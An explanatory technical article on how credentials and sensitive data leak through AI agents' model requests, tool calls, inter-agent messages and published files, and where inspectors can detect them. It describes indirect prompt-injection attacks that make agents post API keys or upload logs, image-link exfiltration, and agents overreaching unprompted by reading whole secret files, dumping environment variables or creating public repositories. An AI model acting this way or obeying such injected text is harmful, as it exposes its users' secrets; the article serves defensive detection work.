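# Detecting leaked credentials and data-carrying tool calls in the network traffic of AI agents

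## An AI agent's credentials, tool calls and network traffic

An AI agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model outputs its next request. Engineers use agents to repair software, and companies use them to answer support tickets and query databases. Much of this work needs credentials, which are strings that grant access to a system, such as passwords, session tokens, private keys and API keys. An API is the interface through which one program calls another, and an API key authorises the caller. An agent that can read a project's files can usually read the credentials in them, and what it reads can end up in a message to another computer.

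Leak detection software on the agent's network path searches the traffic for credentials and for the actions that send them out. Companies have run similar checks, called data loss prevention, on employees' email and web uploads for years. Agent traffic is harder to judge because it is very repetitive and because sending a file's contents to an outside company is often a normal part of the agent's work.

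### One task, message by message

The harness is the program around the model. It builds the model's input, reads the output and executes the actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract in which the model only emits a structured request and other software runs the operation.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a deployment script that installs new versions of a website on servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The script reads its settings from `config/deploy.env`, which contains both parts of an AWS access key, an identifier and a longer secret used to sign requests. The identifier in this example is `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, a dummy from AWS's documentation that has the same form as a real one but gives no access.

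The harness starts the task by sending a request to the model provider, the company that runs the model. The request contains standing instructions, the developer's task, the text of the broken script and a set of tool definitions. Each definition gives the tool's name, a description of what it does and the format of its arguments. This agent has four tools: `read_file`, `edit_file`, `run_command` and `add_comment`, which posts to the team's issue tracker. The AWS key has not left the developer's machine yet, but the request does carry another credential, the harness's own API key for the provider. That key is supposed to be there, and a detector will find it in every such request.

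The model's response contains a tool call, a structured request to use one of the tools. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "read_file",
  "input": { "path": "config/deploy.env" }
}
```

The `name` selects the tool, the `input` holds the arguments, and the `id` lets the harness match the result to the call. Other providers use the same parts under different labels. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the block's type is `function_call`, the identifier is `call_id`, and the arguments are a JSON string that the harness has to decode. One response can contain several calls.

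The call above holds nothing sensitive, only a file path. The harness opens the file on the developer's machine, which involves no network at all, and then packs the contents into a result:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
  "content": "AWS_REGION=us-east-9\nAWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE\n..."
}
```

The harness's second request carries this block to the provider, and the key leaves the machine for the first time. When the model runs on a provider's computers, reading a file sends its contents to the provider, even if no tool uploads the file and no one decides to share it. This exposes the key more than normal use does, because the file includes the secret half. A program that calls AWS sends only the identifier and a signature, while the secret stays on the machine.

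The harness then sends the key again with every request, because the model keeps no memory between requests and needs to be given the conversation each time. Anthropic's loop builds each new request from the original messages, the model's response and the new result. In the rest of the example, the model corrects the misspelt region by rewriting the whole file, runs the script to test it, and quotes the repaired settings in a comment on the issue tracker. The table traces the key through the task, omitting replies from AWS and the tracker.

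| Message | Direction | Key in it? |
|---|---|---|
| First request: instructions, task, tool definitions | Harness to provider | No |
| Call to `read_file` | Provider to harness | No |
| Second request: adds the file's contents | Harness to provider | Yes, for the first time |
| Call to `edit_file`, with the corrected file as an argument | Provider to harness | Yes |
| Third request: the history so far and the edit's result | Harness to provider | Yes, twice |
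| Call to `run_command` | Provider to harness | No |
| The deployment script's request to AWS | Machine to AWS | Yes, as intended |
| Fourth request: the history and the script's output | Harness to provider | Yes, twice |
| Call to `add_comment`, quoting the settings | Provider to harness | Yes |
| The comment itself | Harness to issue tracker | Yes |
| Fifth request: the history and the tracker's reply | Harness to provider | Yes, three times |
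| Final answer to the developer | Provider to harness | No |

Eight of the twelve messages contain the key. In a longer task of 40 requests, a file that the model reads at the start is sent 39 times. Some harnesses avoid this repetition. OpenAI's guide includes code in which a request refers to the previous response by its identifier and adds only the new tool output, so the file is sent only once and the provider supplies the earlier conversation. Traffic inspection that starts halfway through a task would still capture the file if the harness resends the whole conversation, but would miss it if the harness sends only the identifier and new output.

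### Traffic with the provider and traffic with everything else

The table mixes two streams of traffic, which an inspector may see together or separately. The first runs between the harness and the model provider. The second runs between the agent's machine and everything its tools reach, including AWS, the issue tracker, code hosts, package registries and any website. Both are normally encrypted, so an inspector can read them only where someone has arranged access to the plaintext.

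The provider stream has a regular format and records nearly everything the model has read and requested, but less of what happened afterwards. When the model calls `run_command` to start the deployment script, the provider stream contains the command and whatever the script printed, but the script may have contacted a dozen addresses that don't appear in its output. Only the tool stream shows those connections, in whatever format each service uses and usually without the conversation that would explain them.

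One part of the tool stream does have a common format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard by which harnesses reach tool servers, programs that offer tools to any compatible agent. A harness sends a server the message `tools/list` to learn which tools it offers and `tools/call` to use one. The announcement of the July 2026 revision by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project shows a call as a single web request with the name of the tool in a header. If the issue tracker in the example has an MCP server, the body of the request that carries the leaking comment looks roughly like this, with some required metadata left out:

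```
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"add_comment","arguments":{
   "issue":"412",
   "text":"Fixed. AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE ..."}}}
```

This is the same tool call that the provider sent to the harness a moment earlier, in a different message format. The provider's version arrived with a growing history of the task. The MCP version carries only this call, because the 2026 revision removed protocol-level sessions and made every request self-contained. A credential that crosses the provider stream dozens of times may therefore cross the tool stream only once, which gives an inspector there one chance to catch it.

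Some tool calls never appear on the tool stream. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) explain in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that a harness can also start an MCP server as a subprocess on the same machine and exchange messages with it over standard input and output. Nothing crosses the network until the server contacts an outside service, and what it sends may not match what the model requested. The same paper cites an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that sent attackers a blind copy of every message. The model's tool calls didn't include those copies, so someone inspecting only the provider stream would have seen an agent sending ordinary email.

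When a provider runs a tool itself, the tool's traffic does not pass through the developer's network. Anthropic, for example, runs web search, web page fetching and code execution on its own infrastructure, so when the model fetches a page this way, the request goes out from Anthropic's network. The response to the harness lists what ran and what came back, but the operation has usually finished by the time the harness receives it. An inspector on the developer's side can therefore record the call and raise an alarm, but usually can't stop it.

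The difference between the streams also limits what human approval can prevent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent malicious or accidental exfiltration. A developer who reads the proposed comment in the example can refuse it and keep the key out of the tracker, but the provider has already received the key three times by then.

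### Two meanings of "tool exfiltration"

Exfiltration is a leak that someone causes deliberately to obtain the data. "Tool exfiltration" can refer to either of two events, and a detector for one will generally miss the other.

In one kind of event, a tool call carries data out in its arguments, and executing the call delivers the data. The call to `add_comment` does this, as would an email with a customer list attached or a web request with a password in its address. To find such a call, an inspector examines its arguments and destination. The network message looks the same whether an attacker arranged the call or the agent made it by accident.

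In the other event, the model's output discloses its tools, or the calls it has made, to someone who should not see them. For example, a visitor might get a company's public chatbot, which has access to internal systems, to print a list of its tools. This can happen because the tool definitions are part of the model's input. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of that input. The visitor does not get the code behind the tools. Anthropic states that its model receives only a tool's definition and results, never its implementation. But the descriptions may name internal systems, and disclosing earlier calls can be worse because their arguments contain live data. In the running example, anyone who saw the arguments of the `edit_file` call would have the entire settings file.

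An agent that discloses its tool list can also undo access rules that a server enforces correctly. Under the MCP specification, a server may return different tool lists to different callers, depending on the authorisation each presents. If an agent with broad rights repeats its list to a user with narrow ones, the user learns about tools that the server would have withheld. The agent can leak this information in an ordinary reply, without making a tool call. To detect the leak, an inspector has to compare the model's answers with the tool definitions that the harness sent, and know who will read the answers.

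### Leaks without an attacker

Most of the running example happened without any hostile party, and the best-described real case is similar. In 2026 the network-security company NordLayer publicised an incident that its monitoring product, AI Scout, had observed, and TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* gives the details. A quality-assurance engineer told an AI coding assistant to examine some proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an environment configuration file for an access token to GitLab, a service that hosts code. The same file contained production passwords, a token for an internal human-resources system and credentials for a business-intelligence service. The assistant needed only the GitLab token, but it read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an external AI service.

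Later, the assistant encountered a fresh copy of the project without the file, so it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (the named settings that an operating system passes to programs), which exposed more passwords. Its output in that session included an acknowledgement of the leak and a recommendation to replace the credentials.

The account comes from a company that sells a monitoring product, and TechRadar neither independently confirms it nor reports that anyone misused the credentials. The mechanism needs little confirmation, however, because in the ordinary agent loop a file read becomes a tool result, which becomes part of the next request to the provider. The instructions told the assistant to use the file. The problem was that it repeatedly read the whole file when one line would have been enough. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer attributes the repetition to agents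 not retaining rules between sessions, so a warning in one session has no effect on the next.

In a second NordLayer incident relayed by TechRadar, a company's MCP connection to Confluence, a documentation platform, appeared to prevent an assistant from reading certain internal pages. An employee asked whether an API token would give access to the pages, and it did. An inspector that monitored only the MCP connection would have recorded the refusal but missed the pages, which arrived over a direct connection to Confluence.

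Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found another kind of accidental leak at a much larger scale. As a safeguard, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the developer for permission before it runs a command. If the developer chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project. Developers then publish the project with the file in it. Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file in 103,617 repositories on the code host GitHub, and 2,539 exposed secrets in 1,994 of those repositories, or about 2% of them. Claude had co-written the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 repositories with real exposed secrets. (Cybernews does not explain why this total is lower than 1,994.) The secret is first stored locally, which looks harmless,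 and is published later, perhaps by a person and perhaps by the agent. Only the publication crosses the network.

Errico and colleagues call the agent in such cases an inadvertent adversary and distinguish it from software bugs and misconfigurations. A bug contradicts the program's logic, and a misconfiguration grants access that the operator did not intend. An inadvertent adversary makes well-formed calls within its permissions but still discloses data, for instance by exposing a secret while debugging. Checking that each call is valid and permitted will therefore not find these leaks, so a person or program has to inspect what the calls contain.

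The absence of leaks can also mislead. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, argue that testers should score an agent's capability and its handling of data separately. An agent may finish its task and still share unnecessary data with unintended audiences, while an agent that fails the task may look safe only because it never reached the data. Similarly, a week without alarms in a detector's log may mean that the agents were careful or that they never opened the settings file.

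### Indirect prompt injection

Attackers can produce the same messages on purpose. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email, a support ticket or the documentation of a software library, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no access to the agent or its network. Errico and colleagues describe a customer who files a support ticket that tells the agent to gather internal logs and upload them to an outside address. The model receives both the ticket and the operator's instructions as text, and agents cannot reliably tell which to obey.

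A hostile MCP server can also place instructions in a tool's description or results, according to the same paper, so even the first request of a task may contain them.

Errico and colleagues take the phrase "lethal trifecta" from Simon Willison, a programmer who writes on AI security. It refers to the three conditions that make such an attack dangerous: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate externally. The deployment agent has access to private data through the settings file and can communicate externally through `run_command` and `add_comment`. It reads untrusted content when it opens a page of documentation or an issue that a stranger wrote. Removing any one of the conditions blocks this route of attack, but a coding agent without private files, outside documentation or network access is of limited use, so operators inspect the traffic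 instead.

The attack also works in practice. According to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University used text in a GitHub contribution to make Anthropic's code-review agent post its own API key as a comment, and the same injection worked on agents from Google and GitHub. The agent posted the key to the platform it was already working on, so a rule that allowed GitHub and blocked unknown addresses would not have stopped the leak.

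The cause of a leak makes little difference to an inspector looking at one message, because the access key ID `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE` is equally exposed in a public comment whether a hidden instruction or a careless summary put it there. The cause does matter when responding to the leak, since an agent following a hidden instruction may try again by another route, and the next agent can still read the hidden text.

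### Three measures of accuracy

Detectors make mistakes in both directions, and three figures describe them.

- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are real leaks.
- **Recall** is the share of real leaks that raise an alarm.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless messages that raise an alarm.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 messages contain a real leak, and a detector raises 68 alarms, 18 of them correct. Its recall is 18/20, or 90%, and its false-positive rate is 50/9,980, or about 0.5%. But its precision is only 18/68, or 26%, so nearly three out of four alarms are false. Harmless messages outnumber leaks so heavily that even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

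All three figures depend on the definition of a leak. Eight messages in the deployment task contain the key, and a detector might raise an alarm on each of them. If the operator trusts the provider with credentials, only the comment on the issue tracker is a leak, and the detector's precision is 1/8, or 12.5%. If the operator does not, the four requests that took the key to the provider are also leaks, and precision is 5/8, or 62.5%.

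## Deciding what counts as a leak

In the deployment task, the detector's precision rose from 12.5% to 62.5% when the operator stopped trusting the model provider with credentials, although the messages and alarms stayed the same. Anyone who builds or judges a detector therefore has to decide first which messages count as leaks, and can't decide that from the credential alone.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that let a hostile project include a settings file changing the address to which the program sent its model requests. If a developer started Claude Code in that project, it could send their Anthropic API key to the attacker's server before asking whether they trusted the project. An inspector looking only for the key could not have told this request from the program's normal ones, because they all contain the key and only the recipient was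 different.

### Permitted flows

Privacy researchers have a theory for this, called contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information and not as secrecy. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, describe each flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information and the conditions under which sharing is permitted. For a credential, this comes down to who sends it, who receives it, for what purpose, and whether its owner has authorised that use. An operator can write the answers down before any traffic arrives. For the deployment agent, the list might look like this:

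| Credential | Permitted sender | Permitted recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider API key | Harness | Model provider | Authorising model requests |
| AWS access key ID | Deployment script | AWS | Identifying the signer of a request |
| AWS secret key | None | None | Computing signatures on the developer's machine |

Anything outside the list is a leak. If the operator decides to trust the provider with the settings file, both AWS rows must also list the harness as a permitted sender and the provider as a permitted recipient. The requests to the provider then no longer count as leaks. An inspector can read the recipient from the connection and often work out the sender, but the list has to specify purpose and authorisation because the inspector can't read them from a message.

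The purpose of sending a credential matters even when the recipient is correct. The provider's API key belongs in the header of every model request, where it authorises the request. If the agent prints the machine's environment variables, the same key may also appear in the body, as part of the conversation. The provider already has the key, but the model can now repeat it elsewhere, as Anthropic's code-review agent did when it posted its key as a GitHub comment.

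El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, define a leak more formally. Each of their test scenarios has a vault *V* of sensitive fields and an allowed set *A* of the fields that the task requires. Their printed formula has a single allowed set, but their text lets a field be permitted in one channel and forbidden in another. With a separate set *A(c)* for each channel *c*, a field *v* from the vault leaks when:

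*v* is not in *A(c)*, and sim(*v*, content of *c*) > 0.72

Here sim measures how closely the content matches the field in meaning. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.72 by testing different values on hand-labelled examples. For credentials, an exact match can replace the similarity score.

The same paper distinguishes leakage from internal exposure and real harm. Internal exposure means that an agent processes the data in its own context. Leakage means that the data crosses a trust boundary without authorisation, and real harm means that someone unauthorised obtains or exploits it. An expired password in a public repository is still a leak under this scheme, though it may cause no harm. Whether a credential works affects how urgently someone must respond.

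Wang and Zhang tested how much the choice of criterion matters. Agents running on five models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, carried out 389 tasks with email, chat, calendar and similar services. In some runs, a second model checked each outgoing message and could generalise or block its contents. Without that check, the agents disclosed protected information in 46.8% of tasks. The rate fell to 26.5% when the criterion was whether a fact was personally identifiable information about someone else, to 19.7% when it was whether the task required the fact, and to 17.8% when it was whether this sender should share this fact with this recipient for this purpose. Average helpfulness barely changed, from 2.60 to 2.59 on a scale from 0 to 3.

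The lists of protected facts came from an earlier dataset that also used contextual integrity, which may have favoured the last question. The tasks involved personal information, not API keys. Still, the rest of the checking software was identical in all three conditions, so the difference between 26.5% and 17.8% comes from the criterion.

### Requests to the provider and tool results

Credentials can reach the model provider before the agent calls any tool. Coding agents read a project's instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, at the start of every session. Radware's *The New .env* warns that any secret in such a file goes into the agent's context. Suppose a developer adds a test database's password to `AGENTS.md` so that the agent can run the tests. The database's owner authorised the developer to use the password, but may never have agreed to share it with an AI company.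 If the owner did not agree, the first request of every session leaks the password.

Tool results can contain credentials that the agent fetches while it works, as when `read_file` returned the contents of `config/deploy.env`. Whether such a result is a leak depends on the purpose of the task. In the NordLayer case, the task required the GitLab token but not the production passwords in the same file. An operator who permits the token and forbids the passwords needs a detector that can tell them apart within one message.

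Build pipelines, which test and publish software automatically, carry a similar risk because they hold publishing credentials. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the agent inside such a pipeline, could expose the pipeline's secrets when the agent processed untrusted GitHub content.

When a tool result comes from a remote service, there are two transfers to judge. An employee may be entitled to read a Confluence page that contains a password, so the transfer from Confluence to the employee's machine is permitted. The harness then forwards the page to the provider, and the permission to read does not cover that second transfer. Such pages are common enough to plan for. GitGuardian, which sells software that finds exposed credentials, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that about 28% of the incidents it records start entirely outside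 code repositories, in places such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. People often paste credentials there while fixing something urgent.

### Answers, tool-call arguments and automatic links

The model's visible answer is a leak when its reader has no right to the credential. A developer who asks an agent which key a script uses is allowed to see the key, since it is theirs. If a customer asks a support chatbot why an order failed, and the chatbot quotes an error log that contains a database password, the answer is a leak. Both answers travel from the provider to the harness in the same format, so the detector needs data on who will read them.

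Whether a credential in a tool call's arguments counts as a leak usually depends on where the call sends it. The `edit_file` call in the deployment task contained the AWS key but wrote it back to the file it came from, so nobody gained access. The `add_comment` call sent the key to everyone who could read the issue tracker. An inspector that flags both calls has correctly detected the key in each, but only the `add_comment` call delivers it to new recipients.

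Agents often put too much data into tool arguments. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested 100 scenarios on each of five models and found that agents passed unfiltered sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. In more than 65% of scenarios, sensitive data leaked through tool arguments or logs even though the answer to the user contained none. The sample is small, and the data consisted of personal and business records, so the rates don't carry over to API keys.

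Links and images can send data out without any tool call. Many chat programs display an image in an answer by fetching it from the address the model supplied. If that address ends in `?id=AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, the program sends the access key ID to the image's server. A plain link does the same when the user clicks it, or earlier if the program fetches a preview. This is a leak because the server is not entitled to receive the key ID, even though the user is entitled to see the answer. The fetch may come from the user's phone or browser, outside the agent's network, so the inspector may be able to catch the leak only by checking the answer before the program displays it.

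### Messages between agents, and memory

Developers sometimes divide a task among several agents, with a coordinator that gives instructions to workers. Some harnesses also keep a memory, notes that the agent can read in later sessions. Both create data flows that no user sees. A coordinator might send a worker the whole settings file when the worker only needs the server's region, or an agent might save a working password in its notes and load it into an unrelated task a month later. The credential may never leave the company's systems, so whether these flows count as leaks depends on how strictly the operator limits what each agent may access.

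El Yagoubi and colleagues applied a strict limit. They wrote 1,000 scenarios covering healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gave the agents access to 29 sensitive fields, but the task required only three. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ran each scenario both as a single agent and as a coordinator with a worker. This produced 4,979 usable traces, or records of what the agents sent and stored.

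In the runs with two agents, final outputs leaked in 27.2% of traces, messages between agents in 68.8%, and memory in 46.7%. Single agents leaked in 43.2% of their final outputs, so dividing the work reduced leaks in the visible answers but increased them out of sight. Every model leaked more in messages between agents than in final outputs, but the rates varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 28.1% of its messages and 3.3% of its final outputs, while Mistral Large leaked in 96.2% of its messages and 47.5% of its final outputs.

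In 2,076 of the 4,979 traces (41.7%), an internal channel leaked but the final output was clean. About 3,430 traces leaked somewhere, so an inspector that read only final outputs would miss about 60% of the leaking traces. The paper's abstract presents 41.7% as the share of violations that an audit of outputs would miss, but it is the share of all traces, including those with no leak.

Messages between agents leaked data in 69.3% of traces without an attacker and in 66.3% of those with the strongest one, so attackers were not the main cause. However, a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attackers found rates of 28% to 35%, so the level depends heavily on the tasks. It also depends on the definition of a leak, which is inconsistent in the paper. One passage allows agents to pass on the fields that a task requires, but a table of definitions classes all vault data as unauthorised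 between agents. Under the table's definition, a coordinator leaks a patient's name by telling it to a scheduling worker.

Strict limits can also prevent agents from completing tasks. In a trial on 120 scenarios, masking every field outside a channel's allowed set reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents had a legitimate need to share data.

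Credentials are easier to find in these channels than the data in this study. Of the 226 leaks that the researchers sorted by type, 184 were paraphrases, such as saying that a patient is being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code. A paraphrased API key is useless, because the recipient needs the exact characters or an encoding of them. When a coordinator agent sends a message to a worker agent on the same machine, the message may not cross the network directly, but if the worker's model runs at a provider, the worker's next request to that provider includes it. Saved notes appear in the same traffic when the harness loads them.

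### Published files, commits and screenshots

Coding agents publish files as part of their job, so a push to a code host is usually permitted, and any leak is in one file or line within it. The best-measured example is Claude Code's local settings file, which stores approved commands word for word. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows a sample containing a harmless test command and a `curl` command with an access token in its header. The developer approved the `curl` command only to run on one machine, but publishing the project makes the token public.

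Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, but not all of them were in the local settings file. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that 1,379 were in 1,122 current copies of that file. The rest came from older versions of the file, from settings files that teams share on purpose, and from saved chat transcripts. About 1.1% of the 104,185 published copies therefore contained a secret, not the 2% that the larger total suggests. More than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database, and many were passwords typed into commands, which have no fixed format for a scanner to recognise. Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

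GitGuardian's count was much larger. According to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), GitGuardian looked for secrets from these settings files in everything that developers had pushed to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including files they had since removed. It found 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 projects, and 5,343 of those credentials (17%) worked when GitGuardian detected them. This count is closer than Apiiro's to the number of leaks that a detector would have had to catch as they happened, because Apiiro counted only the current copies that a stranger could read in early November 2026.

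The same file also reached npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that the security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages, found the file in 428 of them, and found live credentials in 33 files across 30 packages. A detector that watches only uploads to code hosts would miss credentials published to npm.

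GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The number of credentials for AI services rose by 81% to 1,275,105. GitGuardian also found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid, according to its article on the report. GitGuardian partly blames setup guides that tell users to put API keys directly into these files.

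Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits that Claude Code helped write, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian cautions that developers still decide what to accept and publish. The comparison also can't separate the agent's effect from differences between the projects.

Published screenshots are harder to catch because the sensitive text is part of an image. *PixelLeak*, a report by the security company Glow, describes more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published in more than 900 GitHub repositories. The developers had asked coding agents to show reviewers how a change looked. GitHub lets people attach images to a review through a web browser, but the agents worked from a command line and could not do this, so many put the images in a public repository instead. At one manufacturer, the images included a utility company's billing records.

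Glow reproduced the behaviour with a test project and Claude Opus 5, without any hidden instruction. The agent reasoned that reviewers could not see images from a private repository, so it created a public repository. This made the images available to everyone, not only to the reviewers they were intended for.

Text matching can't find a password in a screenshot, and even software that extracts text from images would not recognise an unreleased product. The destination of an upload is a better sign of a leak. In 93% of Glow's cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a company that checked only its official GitHub account would have missed them. A detector on the network can look for requests that create a public repository or upload images to an account outside the company.

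### Tool definitions and raw tool calls

An answer that discloses tool definitions can be a leak even if it includes no credentials, depending on what the definitions contain and who reads them. Many open-source agents publish their definitions, so repeating those reveals nothing. But if a shop's chatbot prints the description of an internal refund tool, including the server's name and the amount above which a manager must approve, a customer learns how to approach the system and what its limits are.

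Raw tool calls need the same judgement. A developer who supervises an agent may be allowed to see the arguments of its calls, but a customer usually isn't. The customer can still see them if the harness fails to recognise a call and shows it as ordinary text. Calls can also leak later through files. Cybernews reports that Apiiro found secrets in chat transcripts and agent memory files that developers had committed to GitHub.

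### OWASP's lists and the full set of categories

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, groups these problems differently in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*. Most of the categories above come under Sensitive Information Disclosure. Disclosed tool definitions fit best under System Prompt Leakage, because providers place them with the model's standing instructions. OWASP gives the image address that carries data out as an example under Prompt Injection.

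OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* fits agent traffic more closely. Tool Misuse and Exploitation covers harmful tool calls, and Identity and Privilege Abuse covers credentials that an agent uses beyond their intended scope. The entries on communication between agents and on memory mainly concern attackers who forge messages or plant false notes, so a password that an agent saves in its own memory fits better under Sensitive Information Disclosure. Several OWASP entries describe causes, and a message that a detector flags can have several possible causes, so operators who report alarms under OWASP's headings should investigate before assigning one.

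The following table sorts the categories by what an inspector can see.

| Category | Traffic stream | Visible sign | Suitable detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials in requests to the provider | Provider stream, outbound | A credential in the body, or any credential sent to an unlisted address | Credential matching on the body, with an allowlist of provider addresses |
| Credentials in tool results | Provider stream, outbound; also the tool stream if the tool is remote | A credential inside a tool-result block | Credential matching, with a list of what the task may use |
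| Credentials in the visible answer | Provider stream, inbound | A credential in text meant for a reader | Credential matching, with the reader's access rights |
| Credentials in tool-call arguments | Provider stream, inbound; also the tool stream if the tool is remote | A credential in an argument, on its way to a new recipient | Credential matching combined with a check of the destination |
| Automatic links and images | Provider stream, inbound; the fetch may come from the user's device | An outside address that contains a credential or unexplained data | Address parsing, with an allowlist of domains |
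| Messages between agents, and memory | Provider stream, outbound; also the tool stream if the agent or store is remote | A credential or protected field that the receiving agent does not need | Credential matching and a list of fields for each agent; a language model for paraphrases |
| Published files, commits and screenshots | Tool stream, to code hosts and package registries | An agent's settings file or transcript, a credential in a file, or an image sent to a public repository | File-name rules, content scanning and destination checks; text extraction for images |
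| Tool definitions and raw tool calls | Provider stream, inbound | An answer that repeats tool names, descriptions or arguments | Comparison with the definitions and calls in the same conversation, with the reader's access rights |

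## Placing the inspection point and making traffic readable

Most of the detectors in that table have to read a message's text, which encryption normally hides on both traffic streams. Before choosing a detector, an operator has to decide how the inspector will decrypt traffic and which traffic will pass through it, since no detector can flag a message that bypasses the inspector.

### Gateways, proxies and checks on the agent's machine

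A gateway between the harness and the model provider relays requests and responses. The operator usually installs it by changing the harness's base URL, the setting that holds the provider's address. The gateway reads the whole provider stream, including tool definitions, file contents, tool calls and answers. In the deployment task, it handles ten of the twelve messages, including six of the eight that contain the AWS key. It misses the script's request to AWS and the delivery of the comment to the issue tracker, although it reads the `add_comment` call before the harness can execute it.

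Traffic bypasses the gateway if something later changes the base URL, as the hostile settings file in CVE-2026-21852 did, or if a developer installs a second agent and never sets the URL. The operator therefore also has to block direct connections to the provider.

A gateway in front of MCP tool servers receives requests to list and call tools. If the issue tracker has an MCP server, the gateway reads one of the twelve messages, the comment sent to the tracker, which is the message that exposes the key to the tracker's readers. The gateway misses anything the agent does without MCP, as when NordLayer's customer had an assistant fetch Confluence pages with an API token.

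One program can relay both model requests and MCP calls. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* (2026) describes an open-source product from Tuskira that does this. Each agent identifies itself with a key and a profile, which lists the tools it may use. The gateway shows the agent only those tools and checks the profile again at every call, so it blocks a call to any other tool even if a hidden instruction causes the agent to attempt one. It can also act as a credential broker by adding the real credential to an approved call.

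An egress proxy relays every connection between the agent's environment and the outside network, so all twelve messages pass through it. The messages are harder to read there because the proxy has to decrypt connections that the agent's software addressed to other servers, and each service uses its own format.

Two other positions are on the agent's own machine. The harness can check each tool call before executing it, when the tool's name, its arguments and the session are available without decryption. In the deployment task, the harness reads the key in the `edit_file` and `add_comment` calls. But once `run_command` has started the script, the harness can't check what the script does, because the script's actions are not tool calls.

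The operating-system kernel handles every file access and network connection on the machine, including those that scripts make. On Linux, an operator can use eBPF to attach small monitoring programs to the kernel. These monitors can record that a process opened `config/deploy.env` and later connected to an outside address. As Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope*, the monitors' records contain no message contents and include activity from unrelated programs. Some tools address these limits. AgentSight, which the same paper cites, also uses eBPF to capture the model traffic and matches it to kernel events.

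| Position | What it reads | What it misses | Messages with the key that it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway before the model provider | The whole conversation between harness and model | Connections that tools and scripts open | 6 of 8 |
| Gateway before MCP tool servers | Calls and results for the servers behind it | Model traffic, scripts, and tool servers on the agent's machine | 1 of 8 |
| Egress proxy with decryption | Every outgoing message in a format it can decode | Local activity, and tools that the provider runs | 8 of 8 |
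| Egress proxy without decryption | Destinations, sizes and times | All contents | 0 of 8 |
| Check on tool calls in the harness | Tool names, arguments and session | What a script does after it starts | 2 of 8 |
| Kernel monitor | File paths, processes and network addresses | Message contents and tool names | 0 of 8 |

### Fifteen action paths as a coverage checklist

The counts in the table apply to one task, and another agent might act in ways that the deployment agent does not. Toyoda and colleagues drew up a general list of 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect. They compared the paths with eight designs, which are arrangements of controls found in real products. The designs range from no control at all, through various gateways and harness checks, to a control in the kernel. Each path has one of these outcomes under each design:

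- **Checked:** the action crosses a point where the control evaluates it.
- **Bypassed:** the action takes effect without crossing such a point.
- **Prevented:** something outside the control's own policy, such as a network filter, stops the action.

Some outcomes depend on how the operator connects the parts. The next table gives the derived outcomes for four of the designs and groups paths with the same results. The "full gateway" column refers to a gateway that also handles tool servers on the agent's machine, in an environment that blocks all other outgoing connections.

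| Path | Gateway alone | Full gateway | Harness check | Kernel position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-server call over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a local tool server (2 paths) | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| Subprocess, such as a shell command | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
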